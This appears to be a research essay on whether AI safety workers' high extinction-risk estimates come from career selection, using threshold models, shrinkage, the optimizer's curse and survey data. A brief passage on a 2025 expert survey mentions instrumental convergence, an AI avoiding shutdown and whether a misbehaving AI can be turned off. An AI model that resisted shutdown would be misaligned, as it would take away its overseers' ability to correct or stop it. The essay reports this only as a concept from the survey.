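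The field's average is closer than the population's to the true risk whenever the true risk is above the midpoint between them. In the running example, the midpoint is −1.78 log-odds, or about 14%. A survey of opinions can't show which side of the midpoint the true risk is on, because people would give the same answers either way. Someone who dismisses the field's high estimate as a selection effect is therefore assuming that the true risk is below the midpoint. The population's opinion is weak support for that assumption if most people have thought very little about the subject. The basic model also assumes that people who enter the field are no better informed than those who don't, but they may be.

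### When the true values differ

Part of the shift is real when the true values differ, as they did for the pupils in Lu and Smits's exam example.

Suppose each person's estimate is their own true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Let r be the share of the variance in estimates that comes from differences in true values. Someone whose estimate is d above the average has, on average, a true value rd above it. If the entrants' average estimate is B above the population's, their average true value is rB above the population's, and the remaining (1 − r)B is error. The threshold model assumes a single true value shared by everyone, so r is zero and the whole shift is error.

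*Overconfidence and Occupational Choice* (Lazear 2016) gives an example in which r is one half. Workers choose between two jobs. Their abilities in each job average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and they estimate each ability with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 10. Each worker takes the job with the higher estimate. In a simulation of 10 million draws, the workers who chose the first job estimated their ability in it at 107.98 on average, but their true average was 103.99, so about half of the shift above 100 was error and the rest was real talent.

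Some of the shift could be real in this sense, because people have different catastrophes in mind when they estimate AI risk. If such differences made up a quarter of the variance in the running example, 0.58 of the 2.33 log-odds would be real and 1.75 would be error. The real part would mean that entrants tend to have a broader and more likely event in mind, not that extinction was any more likely.

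### People who start businesses

In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia show that fallible judgement is enough to make many new businesses fail, a pattern psychologists often blame on overconfidence.

In the business-entry model, a person's skill and their estimate of it both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so people are neither over- nor underconfident on average. The correlation between the two, r, measures how well people judge their own skill. A business succeeds if its founder's skill exceeds a threshold, and its profit grows with the amount by which it does. A founder who fails loses the cost of entry. People enter if their expected profit is positive, which happens when their estimate of their skill is above a cutoff.

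Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each combination of settings. The table gives the entrants' average overestimate of their own skill, in standard deviations, and, in brackets, the share of people who entered. In the large market, 69% of people could meet the threshold for success, compared with 31% in the medium market and 16% in the small one.

| Correlation (r) | Large market | Medium market | Small market |
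|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 (99.9%) | 3.3 (0.1%) | 3.3 (0.1%) |
| 0.3 | 0.1 (94%) | 1.5 (4%) | 2.3 (0.1%) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 (79%) | 0.9 (11%) | 1.3 (1.4%) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 (66%) | 0.5 (16%) | 0.6 (4%) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (57%) | 0.1 (17%) | 0.2 (7%) |

These figures follow from the inverse Mills ratio, λ, which is the average estimate among entrants and depends on the cutoff. People with an estimate of x have an average skill of rx, so entrants overestimate themselves by an average of (1 − r)λ. In the two smaller markets, the overestimate falls steadily as judgement improves. In the large market, it first rises. When people have no idea of their skill, nearly all of them enter, so there is almost no selection and λ is small. Better judgement keeps some people out, and at first this raises λ by enough to outweigh the fall in 1 − r.

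The 3.3s are not very meaningful. If estimates carry no information, nobody should enter the smaller markets, and a few people do only because Hogarth and Karelaia limited their search for a cutoff to within three standard deviations of the mean. The 2.3 has the same origin. The stated entry cost of 0.1 also seems to be a mistake, because the cutoffs match their profit rule only at a cost of about 0.4. Neither problem affects the general pattern.

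They then lowered everyone's estimate by 0.9, with r at 0.5, so that the whole population was underconfident. In the medium market, the entrants still overestimated their skill by 0.3, because selection added about 1.2 to the population's error of −0.9. In the large market, selection added only about 0.4, and the entrants underestimated their skill by 0.5. Every market had some entrants who failed, including the markets where people were underconfident on average.

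Hogarth and Karelaia conclude in the published version that frequent failure need not imply overconfidence. They make a similar point about surveys of founders. In a 1988 survey, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or more, but the survey left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. This is a fair objection to inferring overconfidence from the survey, though it doesn't show that founders are well calibrated. Hogarth and Karelaia chose the correlations in their simulations, so the simulations don't measure how much of real founders' optimism comes from selection.

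Their founders allow for the error in their estimates. To work out the expected profit, a founder with estimate x uses rx, the correct average skill of people with that estimate. In the medium market with r at 0.5, a founder enters with an estimate of 1.2 or more, knowing that 1.2 implies an average skill of only 0.6. If founders reported rx in a survey, they would not overestimate their skill on average. This raises an objection to the threshold model, in which people act on their estimates without correcting them.

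### Discounting a noisy estimate

A sensible person who got a strikingly high answer might suspect a mistake and discount it. Economists have studied this question for investment projects. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) reports that Brown pointed out in 1974 that forecasts for accepted projects will look too optimistic, because firms do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau later described the same effect for roads and railways. Rasmusen asks what a manager who understands it should do.

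The manager can keep a current policy whose value is known or switch to a new one. The true values of possible new policies, v, follow a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. A member of staff measures the new policy and reports x, which is v plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of v given x comes from splitting v into two parts:

v = m + w(x − m) + remainder

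The weight w should make the remainder uncorrelated with x, so that the report holds no further information about v. This requires w to equal the covariance of v and x divided by the variance of x. The covariance is s², because the error is independent of v, and the variance is s² + σ², so

w = s²/(s² + σ²)

With normal curves, the remainder is then independent of x and averages zero, so the manager's best estimate is m + w(x − m). This estimate lies between the average policy and the report, an adjustment called shrinkage. The weight w on the measurement is smaller when the measurement is noisier.

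If the current policy is worth v₀, the manager should switch only when the shrunken estimate exceeds v₀. Solving for x gives the lowest report that justifies a switch:

x* = v₀ + (σ²/s²)(v₀ − m)

Suppose that the current policy is worth 100, the average new policy is worth 90, and the true values of new policies and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should then reject any new policy that measures below 110. Policies measured at 108, for example, are worth only 99 on average, though an outsider might call the manager timid for turning one down. If the measurement error had a standard deviation of 40, the threshold would be 171.

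Lazear's workers, by contrast, gain nothing by discounting the job that looks better. If they subtract the average error of 3.99 from their estimates for the first job, their average output falls from 103.99 to 103.91. Both jobs are equally uncertain and have the same average, so shrinkage affects both estimates in the same way and doesn't change their order. Lazear's claim that this is true for any distribution of abilities is too strong. If every worker were known to produce 110 in the second job, someone with an estimate of 112 for the first would have an expected ability there of only 106 and should choose the second. Rasmusen likewise notes that the manager's extra caution depends on knowing the value of the current policy.

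Some evidence suggests that managers discount forecasts. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at large American firms, in which 80% thought that revenue forecasts for new projects were overstated and 59% agreed that decision-makers corrected for this. But 37% blamed deliberate exaggeration, so some of the correction may have little to do with noise. Managers can also learn how cautious to be by trial and error, because they eventually see the results of the projects they adopt. People who enter AI risk work get no such feedback on whether the risk was 5% or 35%. If they do learn more later, and the population was right, their estimates should tend to fall.

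Rasmusen's argument doesn't need exactly normal distributions, but shrinking estimates towards the average can fail for other distributions. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 93 and 103, and errors are spread evenly between −2 and 2. If the report is 100, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 98 and 102, so the best estimate is still 100. If opinions about AI are split by one or two big questions, the plausible values of the true risk could form two clusters, and moving an estimate towards a centre between them could make it worse.

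### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

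Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that holds for true values of any size. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, estimate minus true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Because the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

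The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because an option can then rank first by being better than the others. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are −1, 0 and 1. They had originally reported 0.22, so true differences reduce the disappointment less than the first version suggested. Shared errors in the estimates also reduce it. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, choosing the highest adds nothing to that error. In the threshold model, an error that everyone shares is likewise part of μ − θ and leaves B unchanged.

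Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution using Bayes' rule and choose the option with the highest resulting average. In the normal case this is the same shrinkage as Rasmusen's. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes their explanation of why it works. The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the person choosing knows only the estimates. The shrunken estimates are unbiased given those estimates, so choosing the highest causes no disappointment on average.

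Shrinkage need not change the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that people may make good decisions and only expect too much from them. But the choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the online introduction imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels could be wrong by up to 19, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of about 50. Choosing a career in AI risk resembles this case because the estimate of the risk is uncertain, while the pay in the other job is known.

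The main difficulty is finding the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions are supposed to come from, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results can be especially sensitive to the choice of prior after selection. A firm can base its prior on the returns from hundreds of past projects, but Freitas Groff found that, for AI risk, past events support widely different starting probabilities.

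### What shrinkage achieves when everyone estimates the same risk

Suppose, generously, that everyone shares a correct prior, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds, the same as the noise. The weight w is then one half, so each person moves their estimate halfway towards 5% before deciding whether to enter.

If the true risk is 5%, the shrunken estimates still centre on 5%, but their standard deviation is 0.75 instead of 1.5. The 20% cutoff is now 2.08 standard deviations above the centre, up from 1.04, so only about 2% of people enter, down from 15%. The inverse Mills ratio rises to 2.44, so the shift is 0.75 × 2.44, or 1.83 log-odds, compared with 2.33 before. The entrants' average falls from 35% to 25%.

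Shrinkage has cut the number of entrants by nearly seven eighths but the shift by only about a fifth. The number drops so much because, under Rasmusen's formula, a person now needs an original estimate above 54% to have a shrunken estimate above 20%. Entrants' average estimate can fall much less, because a hard cutoff keeps it above 20% however people adjust their estimates before acting on them.

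A correct method can leave everyone in the field with too high an estimate because it is right only on average across the possible worlds the prior describes. The risk is low in some of these worlds and high in others. People with a shrunken estimate of 25% live in worlds where the true risk averages 25%, in log-odds, and the same match holds at every other estimate, including every entrant's. Across all the worlds, about 7% of people enter, and their shrunken estimates and the true risk in their worlds both average 29%.

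But everyone in an actual field faces the same true risk. In Smith and Winkler's setting, a decision-maker faces many choices with different true values, and the disappointments and pleasant surprises cancel out over time. Each row of the table assumes a different true risk, with the original estimates centred on it and everyone shrinking their estimate halfway towards 5%.

| True risk | Share who enter | Entrants' average after shrinkage | Entrants' error (log-odds) |
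|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 23% | +3.41 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 25% | +1.83 |
| 20% | 15% | 27% | +0.39 |
| 50% | 45% | 31% | −0.82 |
| 80% | 79% | 38% | −1.89 |

Entrants overestimate the risk if it is below about 28% and underestimate it if it is higher. These errors cancel across all entrants because high-risk worlds, though less common, contain far more entrants. But if an observer picked a possible world at random and surveyed its field, the average estimate would be too high by about 1.9 log-odds in expectation, because most worlds have a low risk and a small field of worried people.

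The row for a true risk of 50% shows how entrants can underestimate the risk. The original estimates centre on 50%, or 0 in log-odds. Moving them halfway towards −2.94 shifts the centre to −1.47, or 19%. The cutoff is only 0.11 standard deviations above this centre, and λ is 0.87. Selection therefore puts the entrants' average 0.75 × 0.87, or 0.65, above the centre, which is still 0.82 too low. Without shrinkage, 82% of people would have entered and their average estimate would have been 62%, a smaller error of 0.47 in the other direction.

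The field's average also becomes a very poor measure of the risk, rising only from 23% to 38% as the true risk rises from 1% to 80%. The share of people who enter varies by a factor of about a thousand over the same range, so it would be much more informative, but only to someone who knew the cutoff, the noise and the prior.

All these figures are for a population in which everyone has the same prior. If the centres of people's priors instead varied around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 log-odds, and the true risk was 5%, about 4% of people would enter and the shift would be 1.93. Someone whose prior is too high shrinks their estimate towards a number that is too high, so the field selects people for their priors as well as for their errors.

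### Learning from other people's estimates

Should an entrant lower their estimate again on realising that the field consists of people with high estimates? Statisticians have debated a similar question about drug trials in which researchers test several compounds and pick the one with the best result. In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) simulated true effects with a variance of 1 and measurement errors with a variance of 4. With these variances, the correct shrinkage leaves a fifth of each measured effect. Senn found the same fraction for compounds picked at random and for those picked as the best of ten, so a correctly shrunk estimate needed no further adjustment for selection.

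This result assumes that the compounds' true effects are independent. If the compounds are related, their true effects share a component, and each result is evidence about the others. Senn gives a formula for this case, with an example in which one compound's measured effect is 3, the others average 1, and the prior mean is 0. With a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of one half, the best estimate for the high compound is 2 if the true effects are independent. If all the compounds have the same true effect, the formula gives 1.6 with one other compound and about 1.01 with 99 others.

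The threshold model has exactly one true effect, so the second case applies. A person learns nothing new from having entered, because their own estimate already determined that they would. The estimates of the people who stayed out are new information, and a person who could see them should give them as much weight as their own. Shrinking towards a prior doesn't use this information.

Even a little sharing of estimates would have a large effect. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and each person learns the estimates of nine randomly chosen others, averages all ten and shrinks the result correctly. The noise in the average would be only 0.47, and fewer than one person in 6,000 would enter. If everyone saw all the estimates, they would settle very close to 5% and nobody would enter. If the true risk were 30% and the original estimates centred on it, the same procedure would lead everyone to enter.

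Real people do not pool their opinions this completely, partly because they don't regard everyone else's judgement as equal to their own. Someone who has studied the arguments for years has a reason to give less weight to people who haven't. But someone whose high estimate is mostly error can feel just as well informed, and would keep the error by discounting people who disagree.

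## Putting survey figures into the model

Surveys show that people who work on AI risk give higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general. Checking whether the model can account for the difference requires the population centre and the median and spread of estimates inside the field. The calculation below treats AI researchers as the population the field recruits from, which is a doubtful assumption.

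### Two surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The 1,321 who answered the first question gave a median probability of 5% that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard survey, give the mean as 16.2%.

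The paper reports no quartiles for this question, but 47% of people answered 10% or more. Since the median was 5%, only about 3% of answers can lie between 5% and 10%. People evidently chose round numbers, so a smooth curve can describe their answers only roughly.

The figures for the field come from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work. The organisers ran the survey in February 2026, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published.

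| | AI authors | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | February 2026 |
| Answers | 1,321 | 59 |
| Event | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | future AI advances | any |
| Deadline | none | 2100 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 34.1% |
| Spread | 47% gave 10% or more | middle half 14% to 50%, full range 5% to 95% |

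AI Impacts surveyed AI authors again in 2024, but its October 2025 methods *FAQ* described the results as still to come. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI authors said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, but the answers suggest that the population centre may have risen since 2023.

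A panel survey from May and June 2026 shows less sign of a rise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so it need not involve extinction or disempowerment.

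### Why the answers are hard to compare

The safety leaders' question covered every cause of extinction, so their 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. If AI also accounted for two thirds of the leaders' 25%, their figure for AI would be about 17%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 1.85 log-odds to about 1.3. The leaders may well attribute a larger share to AI.

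They also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely and not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The other versions of the 2023 question show how much wording can matter within a single population. The second version was about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI. This is one way the event in the first version could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median was 10%, which is 0.75 log-odds higher than the first version's. That difference is two fifths of the gap between AI authors and safety leaders.

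*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports an extreme case from a 2023 survey of college graduates. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes. The two medians differ by more than 13 in log-odds. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from such large swings, but they did not test this.

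The size of the gap also depends on which groups one compares. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. Both groups answered the same question at the same time, and the gap was only 0.48 log-odds. But there were just 15 specialists, and the confidence interval for their median ran from 1.9% to 14%.

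### Fitting a hard cutoff

Suppose, for the sake of the exercise, that the two medians are comparable. The authors' 5% is −2.94 in log-odds and the leaders' 25% is −1.10, which gives the gap of 1.85. In the basic model, the share of the population above the entrants' median is half the entry fraction. Rearranging that condition gives

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q/2) = 1.85

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.95), for example, is the point with 95% of the standard normal curve below it. The equation has two unknowns. For any entry fraction q, some level of noise σ will reproduce the gap exactly, so matching the medians is no test of the model.

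The spread does provide a test of the model. If 10% of the population enters, the median entrant has 5% of the population above them. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so σ is 1.85/1.645, or about 1.12. The entrants' quartiles have 7.5% and 2.5% of the population above them, which puts them 1.44σ and 1.96σ from the centre. The middle half of the field should therefore span 0.52σ, or about 0.58 log-odds.

| Entry fraction (q) | Noise (σ) | Cutoff | Middle half of entrants | Width (log-odds) | Expected number at 70% or more, out of 59 |
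|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 22% | 23% to 28% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 18% | 21% to 32% | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| 43% | 2.34 | 7% | 13% to 49% | 1.82 | 7 |
| Safety leaders | – | – | 14% to 50% | 1.82 | 9 (actual) |

The model predicts that people in a small, highly selected field should agree far more than the safety leaders do. If 1% of the population enters, half the field should have risk estimates within about five percentage points of one another. In the survey, the middle half of the estimates spans 36 points, and nine of the 59 people put the risk at 70% or more.

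Sampling error doesn't explain the mismatch. If the 59 respondents were a random sample of the field, the field's true median would probably be between about 18% and 34%. Even with a median of 34%, the model would predict a width of only 0.7 for an entry fraction of 10%.

The row for 43% matches the survey well because I chose q to fit the spread, but it would mean that more than two in five AI researchers work on AI safety. Only about 10% of AI authors told Grace and colleagues that they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The fit also needs a cutoff of 7%, which would exclude at least one of the leaders, who put the risk at 5%. The cutoffs of 18% and 22% in the other rows conflict with that answer even more clearly.

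### Estimating the noise directly

The 2023 survey also gives a rough estimate of σ that does not depend on q. If log-odds are normally distributed around a centre equivalent to 5%, a larger σ lengthens the upper tail and raises the mean probability. A mean of 16.2% requires a σ of about 2.4.

A second question in the same survey implies a much lower σ. It asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, which requires a σ of only about 1.3. Much of the apparent noise in people's opinions may therefore come from how they answer a particular question, and that part would not affect whether they change careers.

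Either value of σ creates a problem for the hard cutoff. With σ at 1.3, the gap in medians implies that about a sixth of AI researchers enter, and the middle half of the field should span 0.8 log-odds, less than half the observed width. With σ at 2.4, the spread is about right, but 44% of researchers would have to enter. If only 1% entered, the field's median would be about 60% with σ at 1.3 and 96% with σ at 2.4.

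The safety leaders' median of 25% is therefore lower than the model predicts for a small field with a hard cutoff. A critic who attributes the whole gap to strict selection by risk estimate has to explain why the gap isn't much larger.

### What a soft cutoff repairs

With a soft cutoff, entry depends on personal factors as well as the estimate, so some people can join at 5% while others stay out at 50%. More of the population's disagreement also remains among entrants than with a hard cutoff. The shift in their mean estimate is ρσλ(a′), as derived earlier, so a low correlation ρ between estimates and entry can keep the shift modest even when very few people enter.

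The middle half of the leaders spans the same width as the middle half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.35. For each entry fraction, a shift of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 1.35 determine one combination of σ and τ, the spread of personal factors.

| Entry fraction (q) | Noise (σ) | Personal factors (τ) | Correlation (ρ) | Median personal cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.45 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 99.98% |
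| 1% | 1.50 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 99% |
| 10% | 1.65 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 59% |

All three rows produce the same median and spread, and their values of σ lie between the two direct estimates. The very high cutoffs in the first two rows mean that the typical AI researcher would not switch to safety work even if nearly certain of catastrophe, and that the people who do switch have unusually strong personal reasons. This is less strange than it looks, since the typical researcher may have other skills or commitments.

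The fit is still imperfect. Each row implies that about five of the 59 leaders would be at or below 5% and about four at or above 70%. In the survey, nobody was below 5% and nine were at or above 70%.

The fit is better, but the data no longer determine the model. The entry fraction varies a hundredfold across the table, and τ changes to compensate. A headcount of the field would help, but only once someone had decided who counts as a potential entrant. The correlation ρ is also ambiguous because, as noted earlier, estimates and entry can be correlated even if nobody weighs the risk when choosing a job.

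The population centre is uncertain too. Leaders in AI safety include people from policy, philosophy and other fields, who may never have been potential AI authors. If the leaders came from a population centred on 12%, selection would need to account for only 0.89 of the 1.85 log-odds. The true risk θ still cannot be estimated from these figures.

The summit's attendees were also a selected group. They are leaders, whose views may differ from those of junior staff, and one commenter on the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook. Selecting people with similar views would normally narrow the spread of answers. If that happened here, people in the field as a whole disagree even more than the respondents do, and a hard cutoff fits the field even worse.

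### The Harvard audience

The 89 people in Kestin and Soares's matched sample gave a median of about 50% before the March 2026 talk began, twice the safety leaders' figure. One might have expected a lower cutoff and a smaller shift for them, since attending an evening lecture takes much less commitment than changing careers.

The entry rule p > D/V depends on the ratio of what a person gives up to what they would gain if catastrophe were certain. Both are small for a lecture, so the small sacrifice does not by itself make the threshold low. Someone who values the evening at £20, and would value the talk at £40 if certain of catastrophe, attends only if their estimate of its probability is above 50%. About 180 people came, out of everyone at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and on a bookshop's mailing list, so the entry fraction was probably small.

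A hard cutoff doesn't fit these answers either. With the running example's centre of 5% and noise of 1.5, a median of 50% requires an entry fraction of 5% and a cutoff of 38%. But 43% of the audience gave answers below 40%, so many people must have come for other reasons, such as curiosity or an interest in science talks.

The wording could explain much of the difference from the safety leaders. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that governments will intervene, and believes that intervention would remove the danger. If they put the risk at 50% without intervention, their overall estimate is 25%, the same as the safety leaders' median.

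The answer format may also have raised the figures. People chose from seven ranges, and the median fell in the middle one, 40% to 60%. Unsure respondents might have treated the middle option as a sensible default. Only the two lowest ranges covered risks under 20%, while the AI authors could type any number.

The audience also came from a different population. About half worked outside academia and another 15% were retired. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between academics and the others. If the wider public's estimates have a higher centre than AI researchers' estimates, less selection is needed to produce the audience's estimates.

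Another of their questions avoids the problem of wording, because two other surveys had used exactly the same words. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The comparison with Harvard is weak because the audience included only four undergraduates, and AI had advanced considerably by 2026. Still, a difference this large suggests that the audience was unusually concerned.

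Other groups that are easy to join can also have high estimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of AI forecasters in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, 38% gave at least 10% on a similar question. Taking part in a forecasting survey requires no change of career, so a group's estimates are a poor guide to how much its members gave up to join.

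### Knowledge of AI safety

The gap could also exist because people who study the risk find good reasons to worry. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, about 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The people least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI that is more capable than people) thought that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

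Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, part of the field's higher average reflects knowledge, and the model wrongly treats it all as error. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak (−0.23), so this knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. They knew the terms and were worried, which would produce some correlation even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else.

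Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. This counts against the idea that people are sceptical only because they haven't met the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject. The survey had a response rate of about 10%. It measured agreement on five-point scales, so its results can't be converted into log-odds.

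The 2023 survey of AI authors does allow a conversion. Those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, and those who had thought little gave 5%. The difference is 0.63 log-odds, about a third of the gap between authors and safety leaders. Nearly all of these respondents work on something other than AI risk. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic may improve predictions, but people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

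They report a much larger difference on their question about long-run outcomes. Among people who had thought a lot, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. However, another of their tables lists the first group's median answer as 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10%, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

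### Influence after entry

The model assumes that nobody changes their mind after joining. In practice, people in the field hear arguments for taking the risk seriously every working day, mostly from colleagues who already do. This could raise their estimates of the risk whether or not the arguments are sound.

The Harvard talk raised estimates by an average of 12 percentage points among newcomers who had heard only a little about the subject, by 10 among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among people who knew a great deal. The experts' average fell by 4 because two of them lowered their estimates. If long exposure reliably produced alarm, the experts should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, but their starting estimates did not differ significantly.

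Social influence could also have affected the summit survey, since some attendees answered it after reading colleagues' memos about which risks mattered most. The organisers thought the effect was small because many attendees would already have considered the questions. Strong influence would tend to make people's estimates agree, so the spread in the leaders' estimates limits how strong it can have been.

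### Selection among AI authors

The authors' median of 5% may itself reflect selection. Kestin and Soares note that career choice could bias AI researchers towards lower estimates, because people who think AI is dangerous may avoid building it. In the earlier example, people refusing this work lowered the builders' average by 0.41 log-odds. An effect of that size would account for about a fifth of the gap.

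People also choose whether to answer surveys, and only 15% of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted did so. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the true population centre would be below 5% and the gap would be wider. For example, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only 23% of the authors contacted.

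A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the results, thought a threefold difference implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. AI Impacts adds that respondents received $50, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median was still 5% among people who had thought little about the subject. This is good evidence that a minority of committed safety advocates did not produce the result, but it cannot rule out that researchers who find the whole subject silly ignored the invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few people who did not take part because of their opinions, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents.

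Comparisons between respondents and non-respondents help only a little, because nobody has measured the opinions of the 85% who did not reply. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But neither group's estimates differed much from everyone else's, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the median.
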